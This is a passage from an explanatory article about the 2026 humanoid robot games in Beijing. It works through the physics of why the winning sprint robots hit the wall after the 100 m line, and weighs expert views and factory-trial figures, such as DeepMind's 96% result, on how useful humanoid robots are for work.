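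Later articles seem to have confused this accident with the races. Rojas (2026), in *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds*, wrote that the semifinal robot threw sparks from its waist. This could be right, given the fire in its torso, but it closely matches the warm-up video, and the article appeared two months afterwards. The Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網日本語版, 2026) also mentions a collision with a power box when discussing the 100 m crashes in *人型ロボット100メートル走を専門家が解説 なぜ最後は必ず「壁に激突」するのか*.

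### Stopping distance and the length of the run-off

The distance a runner needs to stop depends on its speed v and its deceleration a:

distance = v² / (2a)

Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a robot that runs 30% faster needs about 70% more room to stop. The table uses the estimated speed range for the final, with 13 m/s as a low case. A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half that of a car in an emergency stop on a dry road. The last column assumes the acceleration estimate's friction coefficient of 0.7, which limits braking to about 6.9 m/s².

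| Speed at the line | Stop at 3 m/s² | Stop at 5 m/s² | Stop at the grip limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 m/s | 28 m | 17 m | 12 m |
| 15 m/s | 38 m | 23 m | 16 m |
| 17 m/s | 48 m | 29 m | 21 m |

These distances leave out any delay before braking starts. Each tenth of a second adds another 1.5 m at 15 m/s.

The organisers have not published the length of the run-off. Baptista calls it "short", and X-Humanoid's staff also said the wall was close to the finish.

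The shape of the track gives a rough estimate of the run-off after the finish. Inami and colleagues measured a radius of about 26.5 m on the bends. If a lap was 400 m, like the venue's skating oval, the two bends took up about 167 m and each straight was about 117 m long. A 100 m race would leave 17 m of straight for the area behind the start and the run-off. That suggests a run-off of perhaps 12 to 15 m, unless the organisers extended it past where the bend begins.

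A robot running at 15 m/s would have to brake at 9.4 m/s² to stop in 12 m, or at 7.5 m/s² to stop in 15 m. Both are above the assumed grip limit, so on these figures even excellent braking software could not have stopped the winner before the wall. Measuring the distance from the finish line to the pad could confirm this or rule it out.

Stopping after the finish was a new problem in 2026. A year earlier, the winning Tiangong Ultra ran the 100 metres in 26.87 seconds, which officials adjusted to 21.50. At its actual average speed of 3.7 m/s, it could have stopped in about 1.4 m by braking at 5 m/s². Operators that year ran behind the robots with remote controls. Chen Bin, who was in charge of athletics at the Games, told the Beijing News in *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) that the operators could no longer keep up.

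### The force of the impact

A robot's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. At 75 kg, that is 8.4 kJ at 15 m/s and 10.8 kJ at 17 m/s. The robot would hit the ground with the same energy after falling 11.5 m or 14.7 m, respectively. The 2025 robot, with a mass of 55 kg (recalled from memory), would have only 4.6 kJ at 13 m/s.

That is little energy for a battery, about 2 to 3 watt-hours. The damage comes from how quickly the wall absorbs it. If the pad compresses and the robot crumples by a combined half a metre, the impact lasts less than a tenth of a second. The average deceleration from 15 m/s is then 225 m/s², or 23 times the acceleration due to gravity (23 g). It is 17 g from 13 m/s and 29 g from 17 m/s.

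At 23 g, a part weighing 5 kg pulls on its mounting with about 1,100 newtons, more than the weight of the whole robot. The peak force is higher than the average because a pad stiffens as it compresses. A robot that hits with one shoulder or an outstretched arm also concentrates the load on a few joints.

With a deeper pad that gave by two metres, the average deceleration from 15 m/s would drop below 6 g. The organisers have not published the pad's thickness. According to the Beijing News, they placed it at the end of the 100 m track to protect the robots as far as possible.

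Even partial braking would have reduced the impact. A robot that slowed at 5 m/s² over a 12 m run-off would reach the wall at about 10 m/s instead of 15, with less than half the kinetic energy, but it would have to stay upright while braking.

### Why braking on two legs is difficult

A runner slows down by pushing forwards on the ground, which pushes the runner backwards. The foot must land well ahead of the body, because if it lands underneath, the backward push acts about a metre below the robot's centre of gravity and tips the trunk forward.

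If a 75 kg robot brakes at 5 m/s² with its feet directly below it, the backward force of 375 newtons produces a tipping torque of about 375 N·m. With a moment of inertia of 12 kg·m², a plausible figure for a body of that size, the robot would pitch forward by about 36 degrees in 0.2 seconds. 人民網日本語版 describes the same outcome, a robot that brakes too hard and falls face first.

The remedy is to lean back. For the body not to tip, the average force from the ground has to point through the centre of gravity, and the angle follows from the deceleration:

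tan(lean) = a / 9.8

To slow down at 5 m/s², the robot must lean back by about 27 degrees, with its feet pushing on average half a metre ahead of its centre of gravity. At 3 m/s² it must lean back by 17 degrees. A sprinter that is still accelerating leans forward, so it has to swing its whole body back past vertical before it can brake properly, while covering a metre and a half every tenth of a second.

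Braking requires long, reaching steps when the legs are moving fastest, and these steps also risk a fall. The sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang told AsiaOne that small steps may help these robots balance and that they will fall if the stride becomes too wide.

The legs then have to absorb the energy. Stopping from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² takes three seconds, or 18 steps at six steps a second, and each step must remove an average of about 470 joules on top of the normal load of landing. When braking starts, the robot loses energy at 5.6 kW. Its motors can act as generators and return some of this energy to the battery, while the rest becomes heat. If the battery cannot take the current, the voltage in the robot's circuits rises and protective electronics may shut the motors off. X-Humanoid has not described how Tiangong Ultra handles this.

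Spare torque may be the tighter limit. Huang and colleagues' robot had almost none left at top speed. In simulation it often fell when pushed backwards, and braking pushes a robot backwards for several seconds.

Finally, the software has to switch the robot from sprinting to standing. TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint* (2026) lists this transition among the main difficulties, along with the energy and the rebalancing. Its claim that researchers have stopped sprinting robots this way only in simulation is too broad. Cassie returned to a standing pose after its 100 m record in 2022, although it had run at about a third of Tiangong Ultra's average speed. X-Humanoid's staff also say that their robot can make the transition.

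### Running into the bend instead

A human sprinter can jog around the bend after a 100 m race. Scott Walter told Live Science that the robots could not do this. However, Tiangong Ultra's wins in the 400 m and 1,500 m show that the model can run around bends at around 10 m/s.

But the sprinters arrived much faster. On a bend of 26.5 m radius, a runner at 10 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 3.8 m/s². At 15 m/s, it needs 8.5 m/s² and a lean of about 41 degrees. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, its feet would slide above 13.5 m/s, even without braking. A runner at 15 m/s would therefore have to slow down on the straight before turning.

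At 10 m/s, the same soles have enough grip to round the bend while braking at up to 5.7 m/s², so a robot that had slowed to that speed could have finished stopping on the bend. It would still have needed software trained to do this. Tang Jian of X-Humanoid said in Yicai's *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面* (2026) that a robot easily flies outwards on a bend if the algorithm does not control it well, and that his team had spent a lot of time on this problem.

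Guo told the Beijing News that the team tuned its programs separately for each event. A robot running a program trained only for the straight might not have been able to turn at all. Walter's claim would then be true of the robots in the 100 m but not of the model in general. Even a robot that could turn may not have had a clear path into the bend, because the organisers had put a wall at the end of the sprint track.

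### How the team and the organisers explained it

X-Humanoid's developers told Yicai that the wall, which was there to protect spectators, was too close to the finish for the robot to slow down. They said that in training the team could make the robot slow down and stand still. They also said they could repair a damaged robot and replace parts.

The stopping distances support the developers on the first point. The claim about training is harder to judge, because they did not say what speed the robot could stop from or how much room it needed. They also had an obvious interest in blaming the venue. Guo was more open about the robot's limits when he spoke to Baptista, who reported that braking was a major challenge and that Guo thought future versions could brake harder.

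人民網日本語版 puts more emphasis on the robot's delay in slowing down. It says a human athlete starts to adjust one or two seconds before the finish, while a robot begins to slow only after its sensors detect the line, when the wall is already in front of it. The article names no expert for this passage, and the comparison with people is doubtful for a 100 m race because Bolt ran his last 10 m in Berlin at about 12 m/s, barely below his top speed.

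Chen described a different trigger for the stop. According to the Beijing News, officials at the finish used an intercom to prompt the operators, who then stopped the robots by remote control. The autonomy rule covered only the race itself. If an operator took one second to hear the prompt and react, a robot running at 15 m/s would travel 15 m in that time, possibly the entire run-off. Chen acknowledged that even an immediate command could not stop a robot soon after the line.

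Tiangong Ultra could have avoided both delays. Han Gang said its map of the hall let it locate itself to within centimetres. If that worked during the sprint, the software could have started braking at the line or before it.

Braking before the line would have slowed the robot's finishing time. Suppose it is running at 15 m/s and starts to brake at 5 m/s² with 10 m to go. It crosses the line at 11.2 m/s, about 0.1 seconds later than at full speed, and needs another 12.5 m to stop. The run-off might have been just long enough for that. In the final, a time of about 8.74 seconds would still have been far below Bolt's record, but Tiangong Ultra won the opening heat by 0.08 seconds and would have lost it to Lightning if it had braked early.

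Under the rules, hitting the wall did not affect a robot's place, so it was not worth giving up speed to avoid it. 人民網日本語版 calls the wall an accepted way of stopping "passively" and says the competition was about the limits of acceleration.

It is less certain whether X-Humanoid planned to use the wall. The best evidence comes from Gao Dawei, an engineer with the Tianxiao team, which finished second in the final. He told Xinhua in *工程师解密人形机器人百米跑，为啥最后都要“撞墙”* (2026) that the team had adopted a compromise to get the most performance out of the robot. The article is headlined as an engineer's explanation of why the robots hit the wall, so he probably meant that they had given up a controlled stop for speed. But he does not mention braking in the quoted remark, and he was not speaking for the winning team.

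Loss of balance is a weaker explanation. It was part of the crash in the opening heat, but it is unclear from the reports whether the robot tripped while trying to brake or for some other reason. It also cannot explain why so many robots from different makers hit the same wall. They all had a short run-off and raced under a rule that nothing after the finish line counted, which together are enough to explain most of the crashes.

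Guo told Baptista that future versions could be lighter, brake harder and adopt a safer posture. A lighter body would reduce the energy of a crash, from 8.4 kJ to 6.2 kJ at 15 m/s if the robot went from 75 kg back to 55 kg. It would not shorten the stop if grip limits the braking, because both the braking force and the force needed fall with the weight. A lower posture would make braking easier. With its centre of gravity at 70 cm instead of a metre, the robot could brake at 5 m/s² with its feet about 36 cm ahead of it instead of 51 cm.

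## What experts say the sprint shows about useful robots

The sprint is good evidence that a humanoid's legs, motors and balance can now outdo a person's for a few seconds, but much weaker evidence that the robot could do a job, which depends mostly on hands and on working for hours without a fault. The engineers who built Tiangong Ultra and the experts who doubt its usefulness agree on much of this, but they disagree about how much fast legs will help with hand skills and reliability.

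### The makers' case

X-Humanoid's Guo Yijie told the Beijing News that running tests whether a robot can reach any place a person can, while the high jump tests whether it can copy any complicated movement a person can make. In his view, humanoids need both abilities before they can be useful in daily life.

Xu Zhiyuan, the head of motion control at X-Humanoid, said that every event at the Games was closely tied to a later use. He said that even dancing and cheerleading show the agility and steadiness a robot needs for climbing or crossing rough ground outdoors. Weightlifting tests the limits of the joints, which matters for pulling heavy loads.

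Racing also quickly exposes weak legs, waists and circuit boards, and factory robots would benefit from sturdier parts too. But an eight-hour shift lasts more than 3,000 times as long as the 8.64-second final, so a sprint cannot reveal faults caused by slow heating, dust or wear.

Strong joints would help a robot keep working for longer, because a large motor running well below its limit stays cooler. Suppose a 75 kg robot squats with a 15 kg box, and its knees are 25 cm from the line of the load. Each knee then needs about 110 N·m of torque, far below the 800 N·m reported for Tiangong Ultra's joints. However, larger motors make the robot heavier and probably more expensive.

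沈 made the industry's other argument, calling the winning time a report card for a whole supply chain. 沈 cited Honor's Lightning, which gets metal frames for its moving parts from factories in Guangdong. Harmonic reducers, the compact gears in many robot joints, have fallen from 3,000–5,000 yuan each to 1,500–2,000. That makes working robots cheaper, but 沈 gives no evidence that racing caused the fall.

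Two UBTech executives made points about manufacturing that don't depend on how fast a robot can run. Tan Min, the chief brand officer, expected factories to be the first fast-growing market for mass-produced humanoids. Jiao Jichao, who heads the company's humanoid research institute, said manufacturers in the region around Shenzhen both supply the parts and need the robots.

All of these people work for companies that sell robots or hope to. In February UBTech and X-Humanoid launched a research humanoid priced from 299,000 yuan, when similar machines generally cost more than 500,000. The organisers invited factories, hotels and universities to watch the Games so that entries could quickly lead to orders, Xinhua reported in June.

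Han Gang of X-Humanoid made the boldest forecast. He told the Beijing News that humanoids still cannot do many jobs but would match human professionals in many areas within a year. He thought better movement would help the robot's "brain" develop faster. He did not explain how, but it is possible, since a robot that rarely falls can spend more time practising other things.

### The sceptics' case

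Jonathan Hurst, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, told AP that true progress will be measured in warehouses and factories, where humanoids work autonomously for hours and create real economic value. Hurst has an interest in this view, because he co-founded Agility Robotics, which made Cassie and builds a humanoid for warehouse work. His standard is still sensible. A race doesn't show how long a robot works between failures, how often a person has to step in, or whether its output is worth the cost, and a buyer needs to know all three.

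Scott Walter, the RoboStrategy analyst, accepted much of what the makers claim about running, telling Live Science that locomotion was "mostly solved". But he attributed the records largely to mechanical changes made for a single task, including the removal of parts a general-purpose robot would need. "Specialization is easy, general purpose is not," he said. He thought handling objects was the biggest challenge because a hand that is both dexterous and robust is still elusive.

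Walter proposed the decathlon as a better test because it combines speed, endurance, strength and dexterity. He would not be surprised if a robot attempted the human record next year. A decathlon would make it harder to win with a machine built for one event, but it would still leave out most warehouse work.

Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, told Scientific American after the half-marathon in April that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has a human's general competence. A sprint can mislead them in the same way, because anyone who can run 100 m in under ten seconds can also open a door and pick up a cup, but a robot's running program doesn't give it either skill.

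Guo told the Beijing News that robots had reached a high level of athletic performance, but that making them highly stable and reliable would take more work. He expected them to enter workplaces as semi-automated machines at first and become more independent later.

### Obstacles, relay and pentathlon

The 400 m obstacle race at the Games directly tested Guo's idea that running leads to going anywhere. The course had slopes, a seesaw, swinging tyres, posts, a low net to crawl under and a high platform to climb over. X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Tiangong Omni, won in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, according to 紫牛新闻's *“娇羞跑姿”机器人再夺金！拿下400米障碍赛冠军* (2026). *捂脸跑“娇羞机器人”再夺400米障碍赛冠军* (胡, 2026) gave the same time.

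Omni had run 400 m on the flat in 45.66 seconds the day before. The obstacles cut its average speed from 8.8 m/s to 1.6 m/s. A person would slow down too, especially when crawling, and finishing the course supports the makers' argument. But the rules did not require full autonomy in obstacle races, and it is unclear from either account whether someone was steering Omni.

The 4 × 100 m relay on 25 August tested how well several fast robots could work together. Beijing Youth Daily's *“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026) reported that the robots used no baton and completed a handover when their bodies overlapped within a 30 m zone, so Walter was wrong that the sprinters' lack of hands would have kept them out of the relay.

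The winning relay team, Tiangong, took 2 minutes 20.79 seconds, or about 35 seconds per runner, on the same day that a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m alone in 8.86 seconds. It was one of the few teams to finish. The newspaper did not explain why the relay was so much slower, but all four robots have to start, run and hand over correctly, and one robot's speed cannot make up for a missed handover.

The pentathlon came closest to combining the sprint with work. Robots had to run, carry, pass, grasp and go around obstacles, according to 张. Tianjiao's winning Tiangong Ultra took 7 minutes 38 seconds. Walking 100 m at 1.5 m/s takes just over a minute, so the robot probably spent more than six minutes on the other tasks.

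That result is the best evidence that the Tiangong Ultra design can do more than run. Zhang called the winning margin enormous but did not give any rival's time, the weight of the load, or the number of attempts each task took. The robot was probably not in its sprint build and may have been a Tiangong 3.0 rather than an Ultra.

X-Humanoid planned to use other robots, not its sprinter, for the events that involved handling objects. Before those events, it told the Beijing News that Tianyi 2.5-TE would compete in the dexterous-hand, shop, catering, factory, office and household events, and that Tiangong 3.0 would do the emergency tasks.

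### Work tasks at the Games

The organisers held 21 work events, up from six in 2025. According to 陈 (2026), in *第二届世界人形机器人运动会50个赛项确定*, six of the 21 took place in real locations, including a school library and hotel rooms, and others used full-size replicas inside the skating hall. Eight of the 21 tested dexterous hands with jobs such as driving screws, opening bottles and plugging in cables.

| Event | What the robot had to do | Time limit |
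|---|---|---|
| Catering | Take a spoken order, pick up food with tongs, heat it, and deliver it with at least 200 ml of drink | 20 min |
| Vehicle charging | Connect chargers to three vehicles, then unplug and return them | 30 min |
| Emergency | Clear four obstacles, open two windows and set up two barrier posts | — |
| Shop | Collect an order, restock a shelf and return two misplaced products | — |
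| Engine assembly | Carry four boxes to shelves, sort parts and fit valves into a cylinder head | — |
| Powder weighing | Measure out 20 g with a spoon, to within 0.5 g | — |

A café worker could probably fill the catering order in about five minutes, so the time limits were generous by human standards. The tasks were hard for robots because each involved a long series of steps. Gong Xiao, a member of the organising committee, said in China National Radio's *向上攀登、向下扎根！* (2026) that nobody reset the robot between the three shop jobs. It had to determine on its own whether the order was complete and where each product belonged.

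Small error rates add up quickly in such a series. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is:

chance of success = pⁿ

A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes a ten-step task only about 35% of the time. Recovering from mistakes matters as much as accuracy, because a robot that notices and corrects them will finish more often.

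Gong told the Beijing News after the preliminaries that fully autonomous robots had done better than many people expected, but that slight changes in an object's material, softness or angle could still lead them to wrong decisions. He called this uncertainty the central technical problem. A running track has much less of it because the surface, lane and distance stay the same between races.

Even the work events were more predictable than most workplaces. 陈 reported that teams could book practice time on the sets before the Games. The organisers also provided free dexterous hands for training and competition. This helped universities that couldn't afford their own, and probably made the hand events depend more on software than on who had the best hardware.

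Neither Gong nor the Beijing government gave completion rates for these events. The government said only that "many robots" could arrange nameplates, print documents and shred paper autonomously. Without completion rates, a buyer cannot tell how often a typical robot succeeded. Published scores would also need to separate autonomous robots from remote-controlled ones, because these events allowed both.

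One of the few known completion rates from the Games comes from the 1,500 m, which only a fifth of the entrants finished.

### Humanoids in factories and laboratories

X-Humanoid says its robots are already at work. Wang Haihua, a deputy general manager, told Beijing Youth Daily that the company had helped a metrology institute in Jiangsu automate the testing of infrared thermometers, making the process more than six times as efficient. He said techniques from the Games went directly into such work, though testing thermometers has little obvious connection with running. He did not say which robot did the testing, how many hours it ran or what the sixfold gain was measured against.

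In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced a vision-language-action model, a program that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*). The company tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the American robot maker Apptronik, using Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working production lines in Hungary and Germany.

The robot had to take metal brackets out of loose bins in the order the line needed them and place each in the right container. One model kept track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), which noted that DeepMind had not disclosed the number of trials, their length or the pace of the line. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) calls the project a proof of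 concept and reports that the robot's hands have five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom.

The precision of the 96% figure depends heavily on the number of trials, which is missing. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from about 80% to 99%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range narrows to about 95% to 97%.

It is also unclear whether the figure applies to each bracket or to a complete set. If it applies to each bracket, a robot that picks one every 30 seconds would make about 38 mistakes in an eight-hour shift, or one every 12 or 13 minutes. It would fill a ten-part set correctly only about two-thirds of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the robot detects its errors and how long a person takes to fix them.

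The factory trial and the sprint were both narrow tasks in places the engineers could prepare for. The main difference is how much failure matters. Tiangong Ultra needed only one excellent run to record its 8.64 seconds, and it could crash afterwards. A robot on a production line has to be ready for the next part, and every failed attempt lowers its success rate.

The evidence for the sprint is stronger in that referees timed it in public, against rivals, while DeepMind reported the 96% itself. But the Mercedes-Benz trial is far more relevant to Hurst's standard, because the robot used its hands to do a job that a factory needs. A longer trial that also counted human interventions would be more relevant still.

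Other results support Walter's view that hands are the hard part. Controlling an Apollo, DeepMind's previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, picked objects up from a shelf 76.3% of the time and from the floor 45.7%, according to Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. With another set of hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* called the robots "slow and clumsy" at the fiddliest tasks.

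The newer model did much better on some jobs. The figures below come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Task | Earlier baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Moving a hanging mug to a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

Some of these tests may have used a pair of fixed arms instead of a humanoid, since the model can control both. Their results are also not directly comparable with the earlier ones. Humanoid.guide reports a 32% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task, while the baseline here is zero, so the robots or the tasks must have differed.

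The jump from 0% to 93% success on the toolbox lid shows that handling can improve as abruptly as sprinting did, which makes Han's one-year forecast more plausible than it sounds. But the same model still failed at the dustpan almost half the time.
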